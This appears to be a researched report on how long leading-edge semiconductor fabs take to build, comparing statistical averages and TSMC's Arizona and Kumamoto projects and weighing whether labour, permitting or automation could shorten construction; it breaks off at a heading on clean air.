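# How long it takes to build a leading-edge chip fab, and whether automation could shorten it

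## What a chip fab is and how its building time is measured

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that in modern plants measure 300 millimetres across. A leading-edge fab uses the newest processes in volume production. In 2026 those are the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre generations, though the names no longer match the size of any part of the chip. Very few companies run such fabs. The main ones are TSMC of Taiwan (the largest maker of chips to other companies' designs), Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States.

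A leading-edge fab usually takes three to five years from groundbreaking to volume production, when it regularly makes wafers for customers. A company that decides to build one today is therefore betting on demand several years away. How much automation could shorten that time, if at all, depends on which kinds of work fill it and which period is measured. Published figures for how long a fab takes range from 19 months to seven years, and most are correct for the period they measure.

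### How a fab makes chips

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and a dozen or more levels of metal wiring above them. To make a layer, a deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and a lithography tool projects the layer's pattern onto it. A developer washes away the resist that the light has changed, an etching tool removes the film where the resist is gone, and cleaning tools strip off the remaining resist and any stray particles. Between these steps, other tools implant atoms, heat the wafer, polish it flat or measure it. The wafer then repeats the process for the next layer, often through the same tools. At the leading edge, the full sequence has more than a thousand steps. EUV scanners, lithography tools that use extreme ultraviolet light, print the finest patterns. Only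 one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them.

An error at almost any step can ruin a chip, so engineers have to test each tool by itself and then the whole sequence together. Testing the whole sequence is slow because a wafer takes months to get through it.

Most of a chip fab exists to support one floor, the cleanroom, where the chips are made. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab as 70 feet (21 metres) tall, with four levels. Fans above the cleanroom keep its air free of particles and steady in temperature and humidity. The "sub-fab" below it holds the pumps, transformers and power cabinets that support the tools, and the lowest level holds the main pipes, electrical panels, chillers and compressors. Intel says a fab has 1,200 tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. It also says that building one takes about 6,000 construction workers and three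 to five years, but not which event marks the start of that period.

Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, an engineering company that has helped build close to 300 fabs, gave larger numbers in a 2025 talk reported by Semiconductor Digest. A big new fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4-6 billion for the building itself. It may have a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres and 2,000 tools, each connected to about 50 pipes, ducts and cables. Construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. Six thousand people working ordinary full-time hours put in about 12 million hours a year, so they would need roughly two and a half to three and a third years. Intel and Exyte are describing different fabs, and real crews grow and shrink during a project, but this rough estimate helps explain why nobody builds a fab in a few months.

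### The stages of a project

A fab project starts with design and permitting, in which engineers fix the layout and the supplies of power, water and gas, and authorities review the plans. This stage takes 14 to 20 months in the United States, 10 to 18 in Europe and 6 to 13 in Taiwan, according to Exyte's figures in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Construction starts at the low end of each range, in month 14 in the United States and month 6 in Taiwan. This suggests that builders break ground as soon as they have permits and enough of a design to pour foundations, and that design work continues for another six to eight months during construction.

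Builders then put up the shell, which consists of the foundations, frame, walls and roof. The structure has to be stiff enough to keep vibration away from the tools. Will Hunt, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told the business newsletter Morning Brew in 2021 that the shell can take a year or more.

Builders then fit out the shell for chipmaking with filtered air, ultrapure water, gas and chemical lines, exhaust and a great deal of electrical equipment. Hunt gives no separate time for this cleanroom and utility work. Exyte's construction period, which covers both this work and the shell, is 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in the United States. Thirteen months leaves almost no time for fitting out after a year spent on the shell, so Taiwanese builders presumably fit out the finished parts of a building while other crews are still working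 on its frame.

Tool installation follows. Crews move each machine into place, connect it to power, gases, chemicals, water, exhaust and data (called hookup), and check that it meets its specification. Hunt allows another year for installing and qualifying the equipment. This work overlaps too, because tools arrive in batches and the early ones can process test wafers while crews hook up the later ones. A company can also equip part of a cleanroom, start production there and fill the rest later.

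Process qualification tests the whole sequence of steps. Engineers send wafers through the line, measure the chips, adjust the process and repeat until the product meets its specification. Hunt puts the time from qualified equipment to volume production at three months or more. At the leading edge, three months is about enough for one complete pass, so a process that needs several passes is likely to take much longer.

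The last stage is the ramp, in which output and yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) rise to their planned levels as the company installs more tools. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that ramping up a fab takes one to two years.

### The critical path

The critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest in total, determines when a project finishes. Because stages overlap, adding up their durations would overstate the project's length.

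In a simplified example, a fab has one building and one EUV scanner. The shell takes 12 months and the cleanroom another 6, so the building is ready in month 18. The company orders the scanner on the day it breaks ground, and delivery takes 24 months, about what ASML's Tony Yen quoted to Morning Brew in 2021. Installation can begin only when both the cleanroom and the scanner are in place, so it starts in month 24. Installing and testing the scanner takes another 6 months, so the fab is ready in month 30.

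Now suppose extra crews finish the building four months early. The fab is still ready in month 30, because the cleanroom sits empty until the scanner arrives. The building already had six months of slack, and the extra crews only increase it to ten. If the company instead orders the scanner six months before groundbreaking, the scanner and cleanroom are both ready in month 18, and the fab is ready in month 24. Any further gain would then require both faster construction and faster scanner delivery.

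Real schedules have thousands of such chains, but the same logic applies. Automating a job lets the fab open sooner only if that job is on the critical path, and speeding it up further stops helping once another chain becomes the longest.

Fab builders respond to this mainly by ordering early. Austin Commercial (2026), a contractor that has worked on fabs from the 150-nanometre to the 3-nanometre generation, tells clients to order cleanroom systems, special tools, and gas, chemical and electrical equipment at the start, because late orders could delay the project. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, a consultants' article on American projects, reports that mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems have arrived late even when the owner ordered well ahead and the supplier confirmed. The same article attributes an eight-week saving on one fab project to better management, chiefly a central system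 for tracking progress and risks. That saving is useful but small compared with a total of several years.

### The statistical record

The broadest data come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a CSET study that used an industry database called World Fab Forecast. The study covers 635 greenfield fabs, meaning new plants rather than extensions of old ones, that started construction in 1990 or later and reached production by the end of 2020. They took an average of 682 days, a little over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production.

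The table sets VerWey's regional averages beside Exyte's more recent comparison, which splits each total at the start of construction.

| Region | VerWey: construction start to production, 1990-2020 | Exyte: design start to construction start | Exyte: construction | Exyte: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days | – | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
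| Europe (VerWey: with the Middle East) | 690 days | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| China | 701 days | – | – | – |
| United States (VerWey: the Americas) | 736 days | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| Southeast Asia (Exyte: Singapore and Malaysia) | 781 days | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |

New fabs in the United States took 665 days on average in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s, a rise of 38 percent, while the number of projects fell from 55 to 22. Taiwan's average rose from 610 days to 703 and then fell to 642, with about as many projects in each decade. China built 75 fabs in the 2000s at an average of 747 days, then 95 in the 2010s at 675. The countries that kept building held their times steady or improved them, which fits the idea that builders get faster with practice. These figures hardly prove it, though, because a few slow projects could change the American average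 for the 2010s a good deal when it covers only 22.

VerWey attributes the slowdown largely to permits, as the title suggests. But the 918 days are counted from the start of construction, so they exclude months spent waiting for permission to break ground. The data therefore support this explanation less than one might expect. Permits can still cause delay later, for instance where a plant needs approval for particular chemicals and gases, but something other than the initial approvals must account for most of the measured slowdown.

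The sample also includes fabs of every type and size, not just leading-edge ones. Some make older and simpler chips, and hardly any can have used EUV scanners, which entered volume production only in 2019. The sample leaves out extensions of existing plants, which Samsung and TSMC often build. Size alone does not seem to slow a project down, since the 32 Chinese fabs with a capacity of 100,000 or more wafers a month averaged 655 days, less than the average for all Chinese fabs. Still, the 682-day figure is better read as a record of what ordinary fabs have needed than as a forecast for a 2-nanometre plant.

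Exyte's comparison is newer and counts from an earlier point, including permits and design. It puts the average at 38 months for a fab in the United States and 19 for one in Taiwan, and Blaschitz mentioned a very large American-owned fab in Taiwan that took about 20. On average, construction starts 8 months later in the United States and takes 11 months longer. Tom's Hardware attributes the difference to permits and to Taiwanese crews working around the clock. Blaschitz put more emphasis on experience, saying that Taiwanese builders work from drawings with half the usual detail because they do the same job every day. Exyte gives no sample size, and it sells a remedy, a digital model that lets the owner test a plant's systems before they are built. The averages are probably sound as an engineer's rule of thumb, but they shouldn't be relied on for much more.

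### Where the clock starts and stops

These figures differ mostly because VerWey and Exyte start and end their counts at different points. VerWey gives 30 months for American fabs in the 2010s, while Exyte gives 38. For Taiwan, Exyte's figure is lower, at 19 months compared with VerWey's 21 for the same decade, even though Exyte includes permits and design.

Sources differ on where Exyte's measurement ends. Semiconductor Digest reported the end point as the time when a fab can start wafer production, but Exyte's own page, *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, gives the Taiwanese average as running "from permitting and design to handover". Since Exyte is a builder, handover would mean the finished building, and this reading fits the other data better. If Exyte's 13 months of construction in Taiwan end with a finished building, and VerWey's 21 months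 end with production, then about 8 months remain for installing and qualifying tools. The same subtraction for the United States in the 2010s leaves 6 months. These estimates are rough because the two samples differ, and the method fails for Europe, where VerWey's average of 690 days (less than 23 months) is shorter than Exyte's construction period alone. The likely reason is that VerWey's European average includes smaller plants from the 1990s. Southeast Asia is the slowest region in VerWey's data but the second fastest, after Taiwan, in Exyte's, which is another sign that the averages depend on which projects are included as well as on the start and end points.

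Wei's estimate from April 2026 is the one people in the industry now repeat most. An analyst had asked about Terafab, a plan by Elon Musk's companies to make their own chips. Wei answered that building a new fab takes two to three years, with "No shortcuts", and that ramping it up takes another one to two years. A supplier has an interest in telling customers that replacing it would be hard, but Wei had used the same two to three years a few minutes earlier to explain why TSMC could not quickly relieve its own shortage, even though this reflected poorly on the company.

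Wei did not say where building ends and ramping begins. Focus Taiwan reported the extra one to two years as the time a chipmaker needs "to begin mass production", but a ramp usually means growth after production has begun. Volume production would start two to three years after groundbreaking if Wei meant "ramp" in the usual sense, or three to five years after if Focus Taiwan's reading is correct.

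TSMC's plans support the longer reading. On the same call, Wei said that construction of its second Arizona fab was already complete and that volume production would begin in the second half of 2027, at least fourteen months later. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), crews were installing tools there by the October call, and TSMC had narrowed the date to the third quarter of 2027. So by "build" Wei probably meant constructing the building, in which case the one to two years after it must cover tool installation, qualification and at least the start of the ramp. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one fab and a company may leave a finished building empty for commercial reasons, but the gap is long enough to take into account.

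On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Wei gave a still longer figure of five to seven years, again with no shortcuts. This figure is longer than April's because it counts from the start of developing a new process, not because fabs had become slower to build. The process in this case is A14, which TSMC plans to bring into volume production in 2028 as the successor to its 2-nanometre process.

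Other estimates stop at first silicon, the first wafers to come through the complete process. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* puts that at two to three years after groundbreaking. Reaching mature production can then take as long again. In Semiconductor Digest's *Accelerated time to market for future 300-mm fabs*, written when 300-millimetre fabs were still being planned, Gary Gettel of the research consortium Sematech put first silicon at about two years and mature production at four for the same project.

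| Estimate | Count starts | Count stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey, world average | Construction start | Production start | 22 months |
| Exyte, Taiwan and United States | Permits and design | Handover of the building | 19 and 38 months |
| Hunt, stages added together | Start of the shell | Volume production | 27 months or more |
| Semiconductor Engineering | Groundbreaking | First silicon | 2-3 years |
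| Wei, April 2026 | Start of building | During or after the ramp | 3-5 years |
| Wei, July 2026 | Process development | High-volume production | 5-7 years |

A hypothetical American project shows how the building time of one fab depends on what is counted. Design starts in month 0, and builders break ground in month 14 and hand over the building in month 38, as in Exyte's averages. Suppose that tools and qualification take another 15 months, close to the gap in Arizona, so that volume production begins in month 53. Exyte would count 38 months, from the start of design to the handover of the building. VerWey would count 39, from groundbreaking to volume production. Counting from the start of design to volume production gives nearly four and a half years, and including a ramp of one or two years gives between five and six and a half.

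From here on, lead time means the time from groundbreaking to volume production, and any figure with a different start or end is labeled. The made-up project has a lead time of 39 months. Companies usually announce both events, so outsiders can date them, but this definition leaves out design and permits before groundbreaking, development of the manufacturing process, and the part of the ramp after first production, all of which can take a year or more. The dates are also imprecise. A groundbreaking ceremony can come weeks or months after excavation starts, and each company decides when to declare volume production because no agreed number of wafers separates it from a trial run. Many published end dates are still forecasts, such as TSMC's third quarter of 2027 for its second Arizona fab.

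## TSMC in Arizona: workers, contractors and repeated building on one site

TSMC already knew how to build a fab when it came to Phoenix, and it brought a manufacturing process that was already running in Taiwan. But it had no local workforce that had built fabs for it before. Its first Arizona fab is therefore a fairly good test of how much that inexperience slows construction. TSMC has since started four more fabs there, so it is also possible to ask how much time practice saves.

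### The first fab, 2020 to 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC announces the fab and plans production for 2024 |
| April 2021 | Construction starts |
| December 2022 | TSMC holds a ceremony for the first tools |
| July 2023 | TSMC postpones production to 2025 |
| April 2024 | The line processes its first engineering wafers, which test the process |
| October-December 2024 | Volume production starts |

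In February 2022, 17 months before TSMC announced a delay, Nikkei Asia reported that construction was three to six months behind because of labour shortages, Covid-19 and slow licensing. The first tools arrived in December 2022. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told analysts that production would slip to 2025.

Production slipped less than Liu had forecast. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, within the year TSMC had given in 2020. The lead time was 42 to 44 months. Either the remedies worked or Liu's forecast was cautious, but it is impossible to tell which from the dates alone.

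About 20 of those months passed between groundbreaking and the arrival of the first tools, and another 22 to 24 between then and volume production. Wei said that TSMC usually needs about a year to get from moving in equipment to production, according to a news report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki. By that standard, the first Arizona fab took 10 to 12 extra months to reach volume production after its tools began to arrive.

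That estimate is probably too high, since a ceremony for the first tools can take place long before most of the others arrive. Liu said in July 2023 that the project was just entering the critical phase of installing its most advanced equipment. Counted from that month, reaching production took 15 to 17 months, three to five more than usual. The delay at this stage was therefore between three months and a year, and a lack of workers may not have caused all of it.

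### The causes of the delay

Liu said the main cause was a shortage of workers with the specialised skills to install equipment in a chip fab. Most of the difficulty is in hookup. Many of the gases that tools use are toxic or flammable, and they must reach the wafer almost perfectly pure, so crews weld steel tubing to much tighter standards than ordinary plumbing requires. A poor weld can leak or shed particles that ruin wafers months later. A pipefitter from a power station has many of the necessary skills but has probably never worked to those standards.

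TSMC responded by sending experienced technicians from Taiwan for a limited time, which led to a dispute with the local building trades. A pipefitters' union in Arizona petitioned lawmakers to block about 500 visas, and union leaders accused TSMC of blaming American workers so that it could bring in cheaper ones. In December 2023, the two sides reached an agreement on training, safety and the use of foreign specialists. The dispute became public at about the same time as the delay, so it is unlikely to have caused the months already lost, though it may have slowed TSMC's efforts to catch up.

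TSMC had not built a large American fab since the 1990s, so most of the contractors on the site were new to its methods, a problem that more skilled individual workers would not have fixed. An American contractor on its first TSMC project cannot work from the sparse drawings that are enough for experienced builders in Taiwan. It has to ask for details, wait for a new drawing, or build something that another crew later tears out.

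Workers also complained in 2023 about safety on the site, and TSMC disputed their complaints. Accidents and investigations can stop work, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of the time lost this way in Phoenix.

Since then, Wei has stressed local rules more than any other cause. At a university event in Taipei in early 2025, he said that each step in Arizona needed a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. TSMC helped write 18,000 rules where none existed for a chip fab, at a cost of $35 million. That burden should be lighter for the later fabs, since the rules now exist.

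A company that wants visas and faster permits has reason to blame regulation and a lack of skilled workers, while a union has reason to blame management. Liu's explanation is still the best supported, because it fits the stage at which the schedule slipped and because TSMC acted on it at some expense.

### How many workers a fab needs

According to TSMC, about 12,000 people worked on the Phoenix site each day in 2023. They included electricians, pipefitters, welders, sheet-metal workers, ironworkers and carpenters, and were building two fabs at once. Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026) gives a larger figure of 30,000 construction workers, but this appears to include everyone who has taken part so far. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) gives more than 40,000 construction jobs, which is TSMC's projection for the whole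 multi-year programme.

Exyte puts the work of building a fab at 30 to 40 million hours. Spread over the first fab's 42 to 44 months, that is 4,000 to 6,000 full-time workers on average. A workforce of 12,000 puts in about 24 million hours a year, so in principle it could build a fab in 15 to 20 months. In practice it would take longer, because extra pipefitters cannot connect a tool that has not arrived.

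The number of specialists matters more than the total number of workers. Exyte's large fab has 2,000 tools with about 50 connections each, or 100,000 connections. If each connection took one skilled worker two days, a figure chosen only for illustration, the work would take 1.6 million hours, around 5 percent of the labour in the fab. 800 specialists could finish it in a year, but 400 would need two years, even with thousands of other workers on the site. A shortage of a few hundred specialists can therefore delay the project, and the 500 visas in dispute in Phoenix were on this scale.

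Running the fab takes fewer people than building it. TSMC expects 6,000 direct jobs at its first three Arizona fabs. The metropolitan area has more than 140,000 jobs in related occupations. The full programme would support over 18,000 employees on the site, according to Evertiq.

National forecasts of the worker shortage differ widely. *From Talent Shortage to Workforce Excellence in the CHIPS Act Era* (Damanpak Rizi, Roy and colleagues, 2023) cites a projection that the United States will be short of 300,000 engineers and 90,000 technicians by 2030. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics forecast a much smaller shortage that year. They expected the American chip industry to grow from about 345,000 jobs to 460,000 by 2030, with 67,000 of the new jobs unfilled, including 26,400 for technicians and 27,300 for engineers.

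The lower estimate is easier to believe, because a shortage of 300,000 engineers would nearly equal the industry's entire workforce in 2023. The higher projection must either include engineers in other industries or be far too high. But the lower estimate predates TSMC's decision to raise its planned investment in Arizona from $40 billion to $265 billion. The 18,000 jobs planned there would make up about a sixth of all the new jobs in the forecast. Both forecasts cover people who design and make chips, not the pipefitters and electricians whose shortage delayed the first fab.

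### How long training takes

| Worker | Usual training | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician or pipefitter | Union apprenticeship | About 5 years |
| Fab technician, entry level | Short course, then training on the job | 10 days of classes, then months of practice |
| Fab technician with a degree | Community college | 2 years |
| Process or equipment engineer | University, then practice in a working fab | 4 years or more, then 12 to 18 months |

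Community colleges around Phoenix set up the ten-day course for the new fabs. It prepares people to start work, but not to repair a scanner on their own. TSMC says that its technician jobs do not require a degree and that it offers free training for them. TSMC's early Arizona engineering recruits spent 12 to 18 months at its fabs in Taiwan because Arizona had no running production line to learn on.

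A company that knows its opening date three years ahead can train most of its technicians and new engineers while the building goes up. Their training need not delay the opening if the company hires early and has a working fab to send them to, which TSMC had. The first fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. But The New York Times reported in 2024 that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan, so the yields are only partly evidence of successful training in America.

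The construction trades are harder to staff. An apprentice who starts at groundbreaking will qualify after the fab has opened. It makes more sense to train qualified tradespeople for hookup, because they need only the additional skills for cleanroom work, which presumably take weeks or months to learn rather than years. But they have to leave other projects, and data centres compete for the same electricians and pipefitters.

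### Whether money and AI could relax the labour constraint

Labour looks like the easiest limit on fab construction to remove with money. A company can raise wages, pay for travel and housing, add a night shift or bring in experienced crews from abroad. TSMC did much of this in Phoenix. Wei said in 2025 that half of the construction workers had come from Texas, which raised costs. These measures worked within months and required no new technology.

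Recruiting workers from other regions helps a company more than it helps a country. A welder who moves from Texas to Arizona speeds up one project but may slow down another. If the United States wants to build many fabs at once, it will eventually need to train more welders, and money alone does not shorten their apprenticeships.

AI-assisted training could help, though probably by less than its supporters hope. Damanpak Rizi and colleagues propose augmented and virtual reality, in which trainees see instructions laid over a real machine or practise on a simulated one. This is attractive in a fab, where real tools cost millions of dollars and are needed for making wafers. Such training suits technicians, whose work consists largely of procedures on known equipment.

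AI tutoring suits an apprenticeship less well. An American electrician's apprenticeship typically involves about 8,000 hours of paid work and 900 hours of classes, so halving the class time would save 450 hours, or about 5 percent of the total. A larger gain would have to come from the practical hours. For example, if a headset guided a less experienced worker through each weld and a camera checked the result, one expert could supervise more people. Unions, insurers and inspectors would have to accept this, because it would change who is allowed to do the work as well as how fast they learn.

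Training also doesn't keep people in the job. Damanpak Rizi and colleagues describe high turnover in fabs, which they link to inflexible hours, the lack of remote work and lower pay than in chip design. Higher wages would directly address some of this.

After its tools arrived, the first Arizona fab took 10 to 12 months longer than TSMC's usual year. Having all the installers it needed could have saved at most those extra months. More workers might also have recovered some of the three-to-six-month construction delay that Nikkei Asia reported. These savings would be large for a fab in a new place, but they would only bring it to TSMC's normal pace. Adding workers would save much less time in Taiwan, where the crews are already experienced.

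A government that wants to speed up permitting can do so as quickly as labour constraints can be eased. TSMC had planned to break ground on its third Arizona fab later in 2025, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025). After talks with the federal government about faster approvals, it obtained an air permit and started in April, up to eight months early. An earlier start does not shorten the lead time as defined here, but it is just as useful to a customer waiting for chips.

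### The later fabs

TSMC has now broken ground on five fabs in Phoenix, and only the first is in production.

| Fab | Process | Construction start | First tools | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4-nanometre | April 2021 | December 2022 | October-December 2024 |
| Second | 3-nanometre | By December 2022 | By October 2026 | Planned for July-September 2027 |
| Third | 2-nanometre and A16 | April 2025 | Planned for September 2027 | Planned by the end of the decade |
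| Fourth | – | April 2026 (early work) | – | – |
| Fifth | – | 4 December 2026 | – | – |

A16 builds on the 2-nanometre process. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the tool date for the third fab. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), TSMC gave no production date when it broke ground on the fifth fab.

The second fab has a planned lead time of 55 to 57 months, about a year longer than the first, despite the experience TSMC gained on the first fab. The main reason is that TSMC did not need the second one sooner. In December 2022 the company planned to start production there in 2026. In January 2024 Liu postponed this to 2027 or 2028 and said that the choice of process would depend on customers and American subsidies. A few months later TSMC added 2-nanometre production to its plan for the fab, but it has since returned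 to 3-nanometre.

TVBS News' *Taiwan chipmaker completes second Arizona facility* (2025) reported Wei's announcement that construction of the second fab was complete in July 2025. Crews were installing tools by October 2026, some 15 months later. If the building stood idle for all that time, excluding those months leaves 40 to 42 months of work, only about two months less than the first fab took. This comparison is uncertain, because crews may have spent part of the 15 months fitting out the cleanroom. GeekRadar describes the 2025 milestone as the completion of the structure.

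In January 2026 TSMC again brought forward the start of production at its second Arizona fab, from 2028 to the second half of 2027, because American customers had pressed for it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Since the schedule could shrink by months at customers' request, it had slack that did not come from robots or training programmes. Wei made the same point about the wider programme on TSMC's later calls, telling analysts in July 2026 that the schedule in Arizona depended mostly on the market and customers' demand.

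The clearest time saving is in the last stage, from first tools to volume production. TSMC plans to complete this stage in 9 to 11 months at the second fab, compared with 22 to 24 months at the first.

| Stage | First fab | Second fab | Third fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction start to first tools | 20 months | 46 months | 29 months (planned) |
| First tools to volume production | 22-24 months | 9-11 months (planned) | – |
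| Lead time | 42-44 months | 55-57 months (planned) | – |

Practice partly explains the shorter final stage. The site now has installers, engineers and contractors who have done the job once, and Wei said in April 2026 that the experience had made TSMC much more confident than a year earlier. But the second fab also has easier conditions, because its 3-nanometre process will have been in volume production in Taiwan for almost five years when it starts in Arizona, and crews had many months to prepare the building for the tools. The planned final stage is only one to three months shorter than the year that Wei calls usual. Repetition seems to have removed most of the delay from being new to Arizona without making TSMC much faster than it already was in Taiwan.

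The third fab will be a better test, because TSMC badly wants its output and has less reason to leave the building empty. So far it does not look fast. TSMC plans to take 29 months from groundbreaking to first tools, nine more than the first fab needed. Part of the difference may come from the newer process or from comparing a first-tool ceremony at one fab with a main delivery at the other. If production started a year after the tools arrived, as Wei says is usual, it would begin around September 2028, about 41 months after groundbreaking and almost the same as for the first fab. TSMC promises production only by the end of the decade, which could mean a year or more after that.

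Repetition has had a more visible effect on how often TSMC starts a fab. The second fab started 20 months after the first, and the third 28 months after the second. The fourth started 12 months after the third, counting from the early work that Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reported, and the fifth started eight months after the fourth. When several buildings are at different stages, a crew that finishes the pipework in one can move to the next and keep using its skills. The site can then add capacity faster even if each fab takes as long as before, though it needs more specialists at the same time.

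## TSMC in Kumamoto: building the cleanroom and utilities around the clock

TSMC built a fab on farmland in Kikuyo, a town in Kumamoto Prefecture in southern Japan, and finished it on schedule while its first Arizona fab ran late. Crews in Kikuyo worked day and night. The project gives some idea of how much plentiful labour and a helpful government can shorten construction, and of what still takes time even with both.

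### From groundbreaking to production

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | TSMC announces the fab |
| 21 April 2022 | Construction starts |
| October 2022 | Foundations are almost complete |
| December 2023 | The building is complete and tools can go in |
| 24 February 2024 | TSMC holds the opening ceremony |
| By 23 December 2024 | Volume production starts |

TSMC broke ground in Kumamoto in April 2022 (Jeong, *TSMC Begins Construction of Semiconductor Plant in Kumamoto, Japan*; TSMC, 2024) and held the opening ceremony in February 2024. Production began in December 2024, 32 months after groundbreaking and in the month TSMC had targeted when it broke ground. According to TrendForce, the prefecture's governor said the prefecture had heard on 23 December that production had begun, and TSMC confirmed the news four days later.

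Press accounts often make the project look faster than this. Asia Economy's *TSMC's 'Three' Speed Battle Secrets* praises TSMC for building the fab in 28 months, but that counts from the announcement to the opening ceremony. Production began 38 months after the announcement. Lin (2024), in *Morris Chang*, reports that construction took only 20 months and compares this with VerWey's average of 584 days for Japanese fabs. VerWey's figure, however, runs to the start of production, which took 977 days in Kumamoto. The fab was therefore fast compared with recent large projects abroad, but slower than the average for earlier Japanese fabs.

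Most of Kumamoto's lead over Arizona came after the tools began to arrive. Both fabs took 20 months to get from groundbreaking to the first tools. Kumamoto then reached volume production in 12 months, TSMC's usual pace, while Arizona took 22 to 24. Kumamoto's builders may also have been several months faster, since Arizona probably held its ceremony for the first tools early.

### Why it is not a leading-edge case

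TSMC equipped the Kumamoto fab for its 22/28-nanometre and 12/16-nanometre processes. It had run the older process in volume for more than a decade and the newer one for most of a decade, so the engineers arrived with recipes that already worked. Both processes need far fewer steps than a 2-nanometre process and no EUV scanners. TSMC reported "very good yield" at Kumamoto at the end of 2024, as one would expect of a mature process. The fab was built quickly, but its 12 months from tools to production are a poor guide to a leading-edge ramp.

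A second fab next door will be leading-edge. TSMC planned to start building it by the end of 2024, but delayed because the first project had congested local roads (Chiang and Wang, *TSMC's second Kumamoto fab to break ground after July 2025*, 2025). Construction began in October 2025 (TechNode, *TSMC begins construction of Kumamoto second fab with $13.9 billion investment*, 2025). In February 2026 TSMC switched the fab from 6-nanometre to 3-nanometre chips. It now plans to start production in December 2028, at 6,000 wafers a month in the first phase instead of 48,000 (Newtalk, *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格*, 2026). That would be a lead time of 38 months, six more than the first fab's, but because the plan changed during construction, it is hard to attribute all six extra months to the newer process.

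### Building around the clock

Taipei Times (2024) reports that Kajima, the general contractor, recruited 7,000 workers from across Japan. A job that normally paid ¥30,000 paid ¥50,000 at the TSMC site, and housing was ready for them. Crews worked in three shifts, and residents told a Japanese newspaper that work stopped only on New Year's Day. Once the building was ready, engineers installed the tools in four shifts a day.

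Working through the night seems to have shortened construction by fitting a fairly normal amount of work into fewer months, rather than by reducing the work. Lin puts the workforce at more than 6,000 people a day. If 6,000 people had each worked eight hours every day for those 20 months, the total would have been about 29 million hours, close to the bottom of Exyte's range for a large fab. The true total was probably lower, since a site does not keep its peak workforce throughout construction.

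Working around the clock saved less time than the extra hours might suggest. A site that works 50 hours a week has less than a third of the working time of one that never closes. Yet Yuichi Horita, the president of TSMC's Japanese subsidiary, said in October 2022 that such construction usually takes two to three years, so finishing in 20 months saved between 4 and 16 months. One reason is that some large projects already use extra shifts, which makes the difference in hours smaller. Crews also get in each other's way, deliveries don't speed up to match the longer hours, and some steps cannot go faster however many people are available. By 2023 the site had more labour than it could use, and one worker told Taipei Times of turning up to find there was nothing to do.

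The government's help mattered most before groundbreaking. Kikuyo had set aside the 21-hectare plot in 2018 in case Sony, which makes camera sensors nearby, wanted to expand. Sony asked to buy it in July 2021, and site preparation reportedly began that September, seven months before the official start. Japan passed a subsidy law in December and paid for about half of the roughly $8 billion plant. Asia Economy says it usually takes about two years to get from announcing a fab to breaking ground, but here it took six months. Sony, a minority investor, also helped with permits, water and electricity.

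Other countries could copy much of this, but it would cost them more. South Korea's limit of 52 working hours a week would still allow round-the-clock construction, since four crews working 42 hours each would cover all 168 hours. Asia Economy treats the limit as an obstacle to building this fast, but finding enough workers for four crews is the harder problem.

### Foundations and floors

A design-stage assessment that 高橋 (2022) prepared for the prefecture describes a fab and utility building with two basement levels, four floors above ground and a floor area of 226,423 square metres. The frame is steel encased in reinforced concrete, with 25 percent more earthquake strength than the building code requires. Lin puts the cleanroom at about 45,000 square metres, so roughly four fifths of the floor area serves other purposes.

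The structure must be strong, but it must also vibrate very little, because floor movement during a lithography exposure blurs the pattern. Engineers set the limit using criteria that run from VC-A to VC-E, each allowing half as much vibration as the one before. Demanding tools need VC-D, about 6 micrometres per second in any narrow band of frequencies, or VC-E, about 3, whereas people only begin to feel a floor move at around 100 micrometres per second.

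To meet these limits, builders carry the foundations down to firm ground and set the columns close together. The cleanroom floor rests on a "waffle" slab, a thick concrete grid with holes that let air through. Pumps and chillers stand on springs or separate foundations, and a gap between the fab and the utility building keeps vibration from crossing. Engineers then measure vibration on the finished floor, first with the machinery off and later with it running. Fixing a bad result is slow and expensive, so there is little to gain from rushing the slab.

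A magnitude 7 earthquake shook the finished building on 28 July 2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC*, reported that a day later the utilities were running normally and work on the second fab had resumed, but engineers were still inspecting and recalibrating the tools. Chiang (2026), in *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations*, reported on 4 August that the fab was back to normal.

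### Clean air

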